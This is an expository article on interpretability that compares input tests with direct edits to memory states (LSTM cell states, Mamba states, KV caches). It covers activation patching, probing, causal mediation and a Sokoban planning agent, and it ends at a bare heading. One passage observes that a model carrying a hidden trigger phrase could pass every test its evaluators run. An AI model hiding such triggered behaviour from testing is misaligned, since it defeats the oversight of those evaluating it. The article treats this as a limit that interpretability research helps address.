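# Intervening on memory states rather than inputs in recurrent and sequential agents

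## Where sequential models keep their past, and two ways to change it

A sequential model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in its input piece by piece, such as words, camera frames or positions in a game, and produces an output at each step. If the outputs are actions that affect its later inputs, the model is an agent. Most useful sequential tasks need some memory. For example, a robot looking at a closed drawer should open it only if it hasn't already searched it, but the camera image is the same in both cases. Researchers can study how a model uses its past by changing the inputs it received, or by leaving the inputs alone and changing its memory directly. The two methods test different things, and how they differ depends on where the model stores its memory.

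Almost every sequential model fits one pair of equations:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $y_t$ is the output, and $h_t$ is whatever the model carries forward. The functions $f$ and $g$ are fixed after training. Earlier inputs appear in neither equation, so they can affect $y_t$ only through $h_{t-1}$. We call $h_{t-1}$ the memory state, meaning everything inside the model, apart from its weights and current input, through which the past can affect the next output. If two histories produce the same memory state, the model will give the same outputs for the same later inputs.

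### What the memory consists of

In a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, each layer carries two vectors forward. One is the cell state, which the network updates by

$$c_t = F_t \odot c_{t-1} + I_t \odot G_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. $G_t$ holds candidate new content, and $F_t$ and $I_t$ are gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content survives and how much new content enters. The other vector is the hidden state, $O_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, in which a further gate controls how much of the cell shows. The gates depend on the current input and the previous hidden state. Both vectors therefore influence later steps, as *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) points out for the cell state, and an experimenter who overwrites only the hidden state leaves the old history in the cell.

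State-space models, of which the Mamba family of language models is the best known, use a linear update instead. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write it for a single layer as

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are now the layer's own input and output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state persists, $B_t$ what enters, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. Because the update is linear, one can follow an edit exactly. Add a vector $\delta$ to $s_t$ in one layer, keep the text the same, and $k$ steps later that layer's state is off by $A_{t+k}\cdots A_{t+1}\delta$. Its output is off by $C_{t+k}$ times that. So the edit fades or lasts according to the $A$ matrices, and it has no visible effect at a step where $C$ happens to read out other directions.

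LSTM and state-space memories are both recurrent states, which have a fixed size and change at every step. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding et al., 2018) examines an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. Each unit has a hidden value and a cell value, so the state holds 2 × 2 × 650 = 2,600 numbers, however long the sentence is.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, instead keeps its past as a growing list of vectors. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes three vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses these to compute a weighted sum of the values. The model stores old keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. *Bottlenecked Transformers*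 (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) fits this into the general equation by letting $h_t$ stand for all keys and values in all layers up to token $t$, so each update only appends to the state. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, adds 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token, or about 18 million for a thousand-token prompt. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes such a transformer as a recurrent network whose hidden state has no size limit.

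The cache can fully replace the text it was computed from. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that entries for earlier tokens never change when later tokens arrive, and that next-token scores computed from the cache equal those computed by reprocessing the whole text. On real hardware, rounding causes tiny differences, so *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) compares the chosen tokens as well as the raw scores. Some recent models combine a KV cache with a recurrent state, and their memory state consists of both. In Qwen3.5-4B, for example, 24 of the 32 attention layers use linear attention with a fixed-size recurrent state, and the other 8 use a KV cache.

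### Why the residual stream is not a memory

Much interpretability work on transformers deals with the residual stream, the running vector at one token position that each layer reads from and adds to. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the simplified form

$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t))$$

for layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, handles every position separately. Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one token position to another, as *Sightline* (2026) notes. The residual stream runs upward through the layers and ends in a prediction, and the next token starts a new one. Whatever that new stream takes from earlier tokens arrives through their keys and values. The same division holds in Mamba, where, in Wang and Reid's words,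 "the residual stream is token-local while the state compresses the prefix".

Depth further limits what later positions can read from earlier ones. An attention head in layer 3 can draw on earlier positions only as they stood at layer 3, a constraint that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls counterintuitive. If a result first appears in layer 20 at one position, later positions can therefore read it only from layer 21 upward. They can access what the last layer adds only through the token that the model then generates.

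That exception is a second memory channel. A language model receives each token it generates as its next input, so an intermediate result can persist as written text as well as in the KV cache. Agents have a similar channel in their surroundings, since a door left open is a record of a past action. This complicates experiments, because once an edited model generates a different token, its inputs change too, and its later behaviour reflects both the edit and the new text. To avoid this, researchers can score only the first output after the edit, or they can feed the model a fixed continuation regardless of what it would have written, which is called teacher forcing. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) let their models write freely when measuring behaviour and used teacher forcing to trace an effect token by token.

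### Changing the input, changing the memory

In an input perturbation, the researcher replaces an earlier input $x_k$ and runs the model again with the same weights and other inputs. The model then recomputes every memory state from $h_k$ onward and every output. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, class such tests as behavioural because they treat the model as a black box and relate its inputs to its outputs. A major advantage of these tests is that the model reaches its new memory through its ordinary processing, but everything downstream of the replaced input changes at once.

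In a memory intervention, the model processes the original inputs $x_1$ to $x_t$, the researcher overwrites all or part of $h_t$, and the model continues with the same later inputs as before. The inputs, the weights and the rest of the memory are left unchanged, so if the next output changes, the overwritten part must have caused the difference. However, the edited state may be one that no ordinary input would produce, and an intact second copy of the same information can hide the edit's effect.

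Often the new value comes from another run of the model. The run that supplies it is the donor, and the run that receives it is the recipient. If the researcher copies the entire memory state, the model's equations guarantee that the recipient will act as the donor would, given the same later inputs. This is a useful check on the code, and it becomes a real experiment when the text or the surroundings also hold a record of the past that contradicts the copied memory. To find the carrier, the part of the state that holds the information a later decision depends on, the researcher has to copy only part of the state.

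### Three operations that go by similar names

Papers use "patching" to describe several kinds of edits, which leave different things unchanged. In transformers, what stays unchanged depends largely on whether the edit happens during or after prefill, the pass in which the model reads its prompt and fills the KV cache.

| Operation | What the researcher overwrites | What the model recomputes | What keeps its old value |
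|---|---|---|---|
| Residual patch during the forward pass | The residual stream at an earlier position, in one layer | Higher layers at that position and at all later positions | Lower layers; all earlier positions |
| Cache overwrite after prefill | Keys and values of chosen tokens | Only tokens processed afterwards | Cached entries of every other prompt token |
| Replacement of a whole recurrent state | The full state in every layer | All later steps | Nothing in the recurrent state |

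Suppose a 100-token customer-service prompt contains the rule "cancel an order only if its status is pending" and has the word "shipped" at position 20. A researcher wants the model to act as if the word were "pending". If the researcher patches the residual stream at position 20 while the model is reading the prompt (prefill), positions 21 to 100 attend to the altered vector, and their own keys and values change from the next layer upward. If the researcher instead overwrites the keys and values of position 20 after prefill, positions 21 to 100 keep the entries they computed from "shipped". If one of those entries already holds the conclusion that the order cannot be cancelled, the edit doesn't change it. Li (2026) tests this difference in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* by comparing caches with only the changed field refreshed against caches with everything after the field recomputed.

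Two studies that combine an original model with a fine-tuned version of it (one that has had further training) show how much the operations can differ. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, replaced the residual stream entering a chosen layer at all positions and had the layers above recompute their own keys and values, which changes what those layers receive at every token. Loos and Eberle gave one model's finished cache to the other and let the second model generate from it, which changes the keys and values that later tokens attend to in every layer. A result from one study may therefore not hold for the other.

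*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a patch that runs every time the model is called but changes activations only during prefill. Without that restriction, it would copy the stored prompt activations onto each newly generated token. The patch still affects the answer because the altered keys and values remain in the cache.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to make them represent a chosen concept more strongly. A vector added below the last attention layer also changes the keys and values cached for that token in the layers above, so it edits the memory as well as the current hidden representation. Oomerjee and colleagues list steering among the methods that change the current hidden representation and leave the cache alone, but this is strictly true only when the vector is added above the last attention layer.

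A recurrent state has no separate entry to edit for each token, because the update blends all earlier tokens together. A researcher can instead replace the state of the whole model, the state of one layer, or the component of that state along one direction. Replacing the whole state of an LSTM means replacing both the hidden and cell vectors in every layer. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, it means replacing each layer's recurrent state and the short buffer of recent inputs that the layer keeps for a small convolution.

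### Activation patching and its recovery score

Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome".

1. Clean run. The model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves its internal values.
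2. Corrupted run. The model processes "The Louvre is in", which differs in the landmark and little else, and now favours "Paris".
3. Patched run. The model processes the Louvre prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher substitutes the value saved from the Colosseum run.

The researcher then needs a number $m$ for the behaviour. A common choice is the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to candidate next tokens, in this case "Rome" minus "Paris". The recovery score compares the three runs:

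$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the difference is +5 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run (the figures are invented). If a patch brings it to +3, the score is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75, so the copied value restores three quarters of the gap. A patch elsewhere that brings it to −2.6 scores 0.05. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1, which Zhao interprets as a sign that the patched value interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. When the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and the score means little.

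The score locates different things depending on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping in an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would find where the model represents the language, while swapping in the Louvre version finds where it handles the landmark. In a memory experiment, the two runs are two histories and the copied value is a recurrent state or a stretch of KV cache, but the score is calculated the same way.

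Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an output that needs two components. Restoring only one has no effect, so a researcher who ran only that test would dismiss both, yet corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the behaviour and corrupting only one has no effect.

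### What a probe can establish

Reading a memory is an older way to study it than changing it, and takes less work. Researchers do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a given fact from internal activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence was singular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that this work peaked in 2016–2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in models. They add that researchers should consider carefully what the presence of information implies.

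A probe is trained separately from the model, so its success shows only that the memory contains the information. Suppose a memory holds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 if a key was red and 0 if it was blue, and the model's output depends only on $a$. A probe on $b$ will always identify the colour, but overwriting $b$ will never change the output. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the information may have changed form. Giulianelli and colleagues found that probes trained on their LSTM's state at the subject of a sentence did poorly a few words later, although probes trained on the later words could still recover whether the subject was singular or plural.

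In the same study, probes on the upper layer's hidden and cell states recovered the verb's number with 90% and 91% accuracy in sentences where the network preferred the correct verb form, but only 62% and 65% where it preferred the wrong one. This suggests that the network relies on the information, but a confusing sentence could have caused the probe and the network to err independently. To test this, Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the network just after the subject, used the trained probes to adjust its hidden and cell states, and then ran it on the rest of the sentence, leaving the words unchanged. Its accuracy on the verb rose sharply.

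## What input tests can show, and what they leave open

Changing a model's inputs is easier than editing its memory, so researchers should know which questions input tests can answer. In principle, they can answer every question about behaviour. If the model's weights, starting memory and random seed for sampling are fixed, the same inputs will always produce the same outputs. A complete list of input histories and their outputs could therefore be used to predict everything the model will do.

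Input tests also work on proprietary models, as Bereska and Gavves point out. Suppose a company wants to know whether its customer-service model still applies a refund rule that appeared 50 messages earlier. It can run the conversation with and without the rule and compare the replies, which answers the question at least as well as a memory edit would.

The number of possible input histories grows quickly with their length. With only two possible inputs per step, there are over a million histories of 20 steps. Automata theory limits how long the tests need to be. If a machine has $n$ possible memory states, any two states that can lead to different outputs will do so on some sequence of at most $n-1$ further inputs. But an LSTM that stores 2,600 32-bit numbers has up to $2^{83{,}200}$ possible states, so researchers can test only a sample of the histories within that limit.

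Researchers also have to choose changes that leave the input meaningful. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) asked a small language model to spot illogical statements. When they replaced a few words to make an illogical statement logical, the model's preferred answer switched, as it should. When they instead added random noise to the vectors that represent the words, the model gave both answers similar probabilities. The noise had apparently disrupted the whole task, not just the fact they wanted to change.

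### What complete data would reveal about memory

Suppose a researcher somehow had the complete list. It would show which histories the model has to keep apart. Two histories are Nerode equivalent if every possible continuation gives the same outputs after either of them. Write $f(u)$ for the output after history $u$, and $uw$ for $u$ followed by $w$. Then

$$u \sim v \iff f(uw) = f(vw) \ \text{ for every continuation } w$$

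Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, traces the idea to Nerode (1958), in *Linear automaton transformations*.

For example, a machine might read a binary number digit by digit and report after each digit whether the number so far is divisible by three. The histories "10" (two) and "101" (five) both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by three. A further digit $d$ turns any number $N$ into $2N + d$, so the two remainders stay equal whatever digits follow, and the histories are equivalent. The histories "1" (one) and "10" (two) are not equivalent, even though neither number is divisible by three, because a further 1 turns them into three and five, and the outputs then differ. All histories fall into three classes, one for each remainder.

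Kalman shows that these classes can serve as the states of a machine. An input $x$ moves the machine from the class of $u$ to the class of $ux$, and the output depends only on the class. No machine with fewer states could produce the same behaviour, and any other machine of this size that produces it differs only in its state labels.

However, the machine the researcher is studying may be a larger one. It might store the remainder in one place, the remainder in two places, or the whole number. Equivalent histories can leave different memory states, although histories that leave the same state are always equivalent. Complete input–output data therefore show which histories the memory must distinguish, but not how it distinguishes them or what else it stores.

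For linear systems, Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, worked out exactly how much remains hidden. His paper treats continuous time, but the argument is the same for the step-by-step update of a state-space model, here with constant matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ and without the direct path $D$ from input to output. If the state starts at zero, an input $x_t$ adds $CA^kBx_t$ to the output $k$ steps later. The products $CB$, $CAB$, $CA^2B$ and so on therefore contain everything that input tests can measure. Now take any invertible matrix $T$ and build a second system whose state is $Ts_t$. Its three matrices are $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$, and

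$$CT^{-1}\,(TAT^{-1})^k\,TB = CA^kB$$

The two systems give identical outputs, although every number in their states may differ. Input tests alone therefore cannot establish a claim such as "the 37th number in the state records whether the subject was plural".

Changing coordinates in this way keeps all the information in the state, but input tests may be unable to detect some parts of a state. Kalman divides a state into parts according to whether inputs can affect them and whether they can affect the outputs. Input tests identify only the part that meets both conditions. In one of his examples, a system has four state variables, but its input–output behaviour depends on just one. Another example is an electrical network with a matched inductor and capacitor. If it starts at rest, the current follows the voltage exactly as in a resistor, and measurements at the terminals don't reveal the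 energy stored inside.

Memory interventions partly remove this limit. A researcher can add a vector to the state even if no input could produce the resulting state, so the edit may reveal a response that no input could trigger. If the edit never changes the output, whatever inputs follow, the model doesn't use that direction, even if a probe can read information from it. Neural networks are generally nonlinear, so Kalman's exact division doesn't apply to them, but Nerode equivalence does because it doesn't require linearity.

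*Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes a theorem by Moore, an early automata theorist, which shows that some machines have a starting state that no single experiment can determine, even though every pair of their states is distinguishable. This happens because each test input also changes the state. A researcher who works with software can save the memory state and restart from it as often as necessary, but one who tests a physical robot through its sensors usually can't.

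### Three machines with the same behaviour

A small example shows what input tests miss. A machine receives a cue, which is 0 or 1, waits for several steps, and then receives a signal to report the cue. There are three designs:

- Machine A stores one copy of the cue and reports it.
- Machine B stores two copies and always reports the first.
- Machine C stores three copies and reports whichever value at least two of them hold.

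All three machines always answer correctly, so no input test can tell them apart. A probe can't either, because it can read the cue perfectly from every copy in every machine. Patching can distinguish them. Suppose the recipient run had cue 0 and the donor run had cue 1. The table gives each machine's report after different changes.

| What the researcher changes from 0 to 1 | Machine A reports | Machine B reports | Machine C reports |
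|---|---|---|---|
| The cue itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first stored copy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second stored copy | (no second copy) | 0 | 0 |
| The first and second copies together | (no second copy) | 1 | 1 |

Input tests therefore don't show which part of the memory is the carrier. In machine B it is the first copy. In machine C no single copy is the carrier, so a researcher who patched the copies one at a time would see no effect. Patching pairs would reveal that the copies matter, but a memory with 100 candidate parts has 4,950 pairs, and a larger vote would require changing more than two parts at once.

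Similar compensation occurs in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They looked at layers that process a single token, not at memory over time. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts and measured how the remaining layers responded. When they replaced the output of an attention layer that supported the model's answer, a later attention layer often supported it more strongly, and some MLP layers that normally worked against the answer did so less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

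A backup differs from a vote because it does little until the original is missing. If a memory had such a backup, a patch would make the part the model normally uses look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues make the same point about layers, warning against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

Machine C's memory can also be put into states that no input produces. Its three copies are 0, 0, 0 after a cue of 0 and 1, 1, 1 after a cue of 1. Patching one copy after a cue of 0 creates the mixed state 1, 0, 0. Suppose a variant of C reports an error whenever its copies disagree. No input test can distinguish this variant from C, but the two respond differently to the patch. This difference matters if hardware faults or lossy compression could corrupt a copy. If mixed states never arise in use, the patch reveals something about the machine's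 wiring but may mislead a researcher about how it normally works.

In a real model, the more important states may be ones that some input could produce but that none of the researcher's inputs do. For example, a model might behave differently after a specific code phrase. A researcher who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to test it, so the model will probably pass every test. Editing the memory could in principle expose the behaviour without the phrase, but the researcher would still have to find the right edit.

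### Recalling a conclusion or working it out again

The machines so far only repeat the cue. Suppose instead that the machine must turn the cue into a direction, "left" for 0 and "right" for 1. Machine D stores the cue and works out the direction when the signal arrives. Machine E works out the direction as soon as it receives the cue, stores both the cue and the direction, and reports the stored direction when the signal arrives. Again, the two machines always give the same answer as each other.

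Now the researcher gives both machines the cue 0, waits, and changes the stored cue to 1 just before the signal. Machine D answers "right" because it reads the cue again and works out the direction then. Machine E still answers "left" because it has already worked out a direction and stored it. Changing that stored direction would change its answer. Yeo and colleagues argue that attributing an answer to parts of the input shows which parts are important but not how the model processes them.

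If the researcher changes the cue before E has worked out the direction, both machines will answer "right". The researcher can find the step at which E stores its conclusion by repeating the experiment with later and later edits. An edit may therefore have no effect only because it came too late. Editing the order status in the customer-service prompt could fail for the same reason.

Input tests can expose this difference if suitable inputs are available. Suppose the machines also accept a correction, such as "the cue was really 1". A carefully built E would update both the cue and the direction, while a carelessly built one would update only the cue and give the wrong answer, which an input test would catch. But the wrong answer alone wouldn't show the cause, because a version of D that ignored corrections would make the same mistake and need a different repair.

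An agent can also recompute its next action from what it currently sees. A program that makes ten sensible moves in a puzzle may be following a stored plan, or it may work out each move afresh from the board. If both methods lead to the same moves, watching the game can't show which one the program uses. An experimenter can test this by changing the stored plan, leaving the board as it is, and seeing whether the moves change.

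### When a changed past also changes the present

In all these examples, the machine's outputs did not affect its later inputs. If a researcher changes something an agent saw earlier, however, the agent may act differently, and its actions then change what it sees next.

Suppose a robot is searching a room. In the original run, an early camera frame shows a closed drawer, and ten steps later the robot is facing that drawer. When a researcher replaces the early frame with one in which the drawer is open and empty, the robot is instead facing a shelf ten steps later. It doesn't try to open the drawer, but this is weak evidence that it remembers anything, because the drawer is no longer in view.

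The following example uses invented numbers. Let $a(m, p)$ be the robot's score for the action "open the drawer" when its memory state is $m$ and its present input is $p$. The original run leads to $m$ and $p$, and the changed run leads to $m'$ and $p'$.

| Memory state | Camera shows the drawer ($p$) | Camera shows the shelf ($p'$) |
|---|---|---|
| From the original run ($m$) | +4 | −5 |
| From the changed run ($m'$) | −3 | −5 |

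The input test compares the two complete runs and gives a change of −5 − 4 = −9. But a robot with no memory that scored +4 whenever it saw the drawer and −5 whenever it saw the shelf would show the same change. To tell the two robots apart, the researcher has to change the memory while keeping the camera image the same. The score then falls by 7 in the robot with a memory and by 0 in the other.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives general definitions for such comparisons. The total effect of a change is the difference it makes when all its consequences follow. The natural indirect effect through an intermediate variable is the difference that results from giving that variable the value it would have had after the change, while everything else stays as it was. The natural direct effect is the reverse: the change happens, but the intermediate variable keeps its original value.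 With memory as the intermediate variable, these become

$$\text{TE} = a(m',p') - a(m,p) = -9$$
$$\text{NIE} = a(m',p) - a(m,p) = -7$$
$$\text{NDE} = a(m,p') - a(m,p) = -9$$

Here the "direct" effect reaches the robot's decision through the camera, bypassing memory. The direct and indirect effects add up to −16, while the total effect is −9. They would add up to the total in a linear system, but here memory and camera interact, since what the robot remembers about the drawer matters only when the drawer is in view. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the opposite change. For the robot, the opposite change moves the camera from the shelf back to the drawer while the memory remains $m'$. This raises the score by 2, so the total effect is −7 − 2 = −9.

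The choice of which present input to hold fixed also matters. With the shelf in view, swapping the memory does not change the score, so the robot would seem to have forgotten the drawer. Pearl has a similar example from medicine, in which a patient takes aspirin only when receiving a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at the untreated level of zero, but it works if aspirin is held at a positive dose. A memory experiment should therefore use a present input for which the remembered fact ought to affect the decision.

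Medical researchers can seldom measure natural effects for an individual, because they would have to observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Natural effects are easy to measure in a neural network. McGrath and colleagues note that the usual difficulties of causal analysis are almost reversed, since researchers know every parameter of the network and can read and change any value in it.

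*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models, with individual neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. Under these definitions, the recovery score from activation patching is an indirect effect (the patched result minus the corrupted one) divided by a total effect (the clean result minus the corrupted one). The score is therefore the share of the total effect that one component can produce by itself. In machine C this share is 0 for each copy and 1 for all three together, so the scores of separate parts needn't add up to the score of the whole.

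### Matched-present pairs

An input test can hold the present fixed by changing an early input and replaying the later inputs from the original recording. This can give the agent a contradictory past. If changing an early camera frame makes a robot turn left instead of right, the replayed frames will still show what it saw after turning right.

A matched-present pair avoids this by using two different histories that end in exactly the same current input but call for different actions. The robot at the closed drawer is an example if it has already searched the drawer and shut it again in one episode but not in the other. Both histories are consistent, and the model reached both memory states through ordinary processing. Since $p = p'$, no effect can pass through the present input. The total effect on the next action therefore equals the indirect effect through memory, which the researcher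 can measure without editing anything.

The current inputs have to match exactly. Otherwise, the robot could infer which history it is in from a clock in the corner of the image or a slightly different arm position. The researcher also has to decide what counts as the current input. Some agent programs send a language model the full transcript at every step, and if the whole transcript counts, two different histories can never have the same current input. The researcher can instead count only the latest message and treat everything before it as the past, which the model carries in its KV cache.

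A matched-present pair can prove that an agent uses its memory, but it can't show which part of the memory carries the information or whether the agent recalls its decision or recomputes it. To investigate this, the researcher can copy one part of the memory state from the run with one history (the donor) into the run with the other (the recipient), as in an audit of robots that act on the memory of a different past. If the recipient then chooses the donor's action, the current input can't be the reason, because it was the same in both runs.

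## A puzzle-playing agent that keeps its plan in its hidden state

Researchers have used the puzzle game Sokoban to find out whether an agent follows a stored plan or works out each move from scratch. The player must push four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

### The game and the agent

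Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a neural network to play Sokoban. Planning programs usually have an explicit model of the game, which predicts the board after each possible move, and a procedure that searches those predictions. Guez and colleagues gave their agent neither. It learned by trial and error from rewards alone, which is called model-free reinforcement learning.

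The agent, called DRC (for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), consists mainly of three LSTM layers whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 hidden values and 32 cell values for every square, so on a 10 × 10 board, including the outer walls, the recurrent state holds 3 × 64 × 100 = 19,200 numbers. The layers are convolutional, so they update each square from its neighbours using the same small grid of weights (a kernel) everywhere on the board. The agent runs all three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and the computation for the next move starts from the state after the last tick.

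After a billion training steps, this agent solved 99% of test levels it had never seen. A large ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory between moves, solved 96%. Guez and colleagues judged planning purely by behaviour. The agent met their three criteria by coping with new layouts, learning from limited data and improving when it had more time to think.

The agent sees the whole board at every step, so the best move depends only on the current image, and a network without memory could in principle play perfectly. If the recurrent state helps, it must do so by carrying forward the agent's earlier computation, such as a half-finished plan.

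An input test shows that it does help. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and made it stand still at the start of each level, so the image stayed the same while the recurrent state kept updating. Six of these "thinking steps" raised the agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. The board was the same with and without the extra steps, so the different moves must come from the memory.

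The agent also sometimes gains extra time to think by walking in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reported that 82% of these cycles disappeared when the agent was made to think for the same number of steps without moving. But the paper added that the details of the planning process inside the network "remain mysterious". Researchers had to look at the agent's memory to learn what the extra steps were producing.

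### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another DRC agent, which they had trained themselves. They guessed that it would store two facts about every square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't.

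If the agent stores these facts, arrows drawn on the board to represent them should trace the routes the agent and the boxes will take. The image doesn't show either fact, so researchers can label them correctly only after watching the rest of the episode.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict both facts from the cell state. Their smallest probe uses only the 32 cell values at a single square and has 160 weights. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. In the second layer, the probes for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions, and the probes for the agent's steps scored about 0.82.

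Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw image to check whether the probe itself could be computing the routes. For box pushes, it scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When the probes were given a 3 × 3 patch, the image probes' scores rose to only 0.40–0.42, while the cell-state probes improved very little. The network must therefore have gathered information from across the board and stored the result at the square it concerns.

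The agent seems to store its plan laid out in space, like a route on a map, rather than as a list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained larger probes, which took a whole layer as input, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only somewhat better than probes that took the image as input.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues edited its cell state. A probe has a weight vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, such as "left" or "never". To steer the state at square $(x, y)$ towards $k$, they added that vector:

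$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations. Without edits, the agent took the short option. The researchers then edited its hidden state to put "never" on the squares of the short option and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

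| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors also sent the agent along the longer path in about 30% of levels, so part of the effect may come from just disrupting the shorter option. The best evidence comes from box routes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

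In another experiment, the edits made the agent play better. Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved none of them unaided, but it solved most when given thinking steps. Edits could replace this thinking time. For example, when the researchers added an arrow to layer 2 showing the agent stepping into the corridor, the agent often moved the box out of the way first and solved the level. A box arrow in the same layer worked no better than a random vector, but in layer 3 the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow.

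These results show that the agent acts on the contents of its memory. They don't show that a single edit would last, because the researchers repeated the edits as the agent played in every experiment.

### The smallest edit that changes a probe's answer

The levels in these experiments were simple and hand-made. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to test a similar idea on difficult standard levels, and they began by defining what they were looking for. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if two conditions hold:

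1. Prediction: a simple model $m$, such as a probe, can recover the action at a later step $k$ from the current memory $z_t$ and the board $s_k$ at that later step, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$.
2. Causality: if researchers change $z_t$ so that $m$ gives a different plan, the agent's actions change to match it.

The first condition includes the later board because the plan has the form "when a box is here, push it left". Turning that into an action requires knowing where the boxes are at that later point.

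For the second condition, Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit than adding a fixed vector:

$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the memory at one square, and $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the desired answer, say "up". The probe's current score for "up" is $h \cdot p$ and the target score is $\alpha$, so the shortfall is $\alpha - h \cdot p$. If the score is already at least $\alpha$, the maximum is zero and the state doesn't change. Otherwise the formula adds a multiple of $p$. Adding $p$ once raises the score by $p \cdot p = \lVert p\rVert^2$, so the multiple needed is the shortfall divided by $\lVert p\rVert^2$.

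Suppose the memory at a square held only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, with $p = (3, 4)$ and $\alpha = 30$. The current score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which is 20 below $\alpha$. Since $\lVert p\rVert^2$ = 9 + 16 = 25, the edit adds 20/25 = 0.8 times $p$, or (2.4, 3.2). The new state is (4.4, 4.2), and its score is 13.2 + 16.8 = 30.

This moves the state a distance of 4, the shortest move that reaches the target score. Changing only the second number would require a move of 5. Any movement at right angles to $p$ would take the state further from where it started without changing the score. Adding $p$ itself would overshoot the target, giving a score of 35 in this example, and would raise a state that already scored 38 to 63.

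For the direction probes, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other possible answers to zero. Even the smallest edit can produce an off-distribution state. The agent began to act randomly when $\alpha$ was too high, and nothing happened when it was too low. The researchers tried several values for each probe and kept the most effective one.

### Easy to read, hard to steer with

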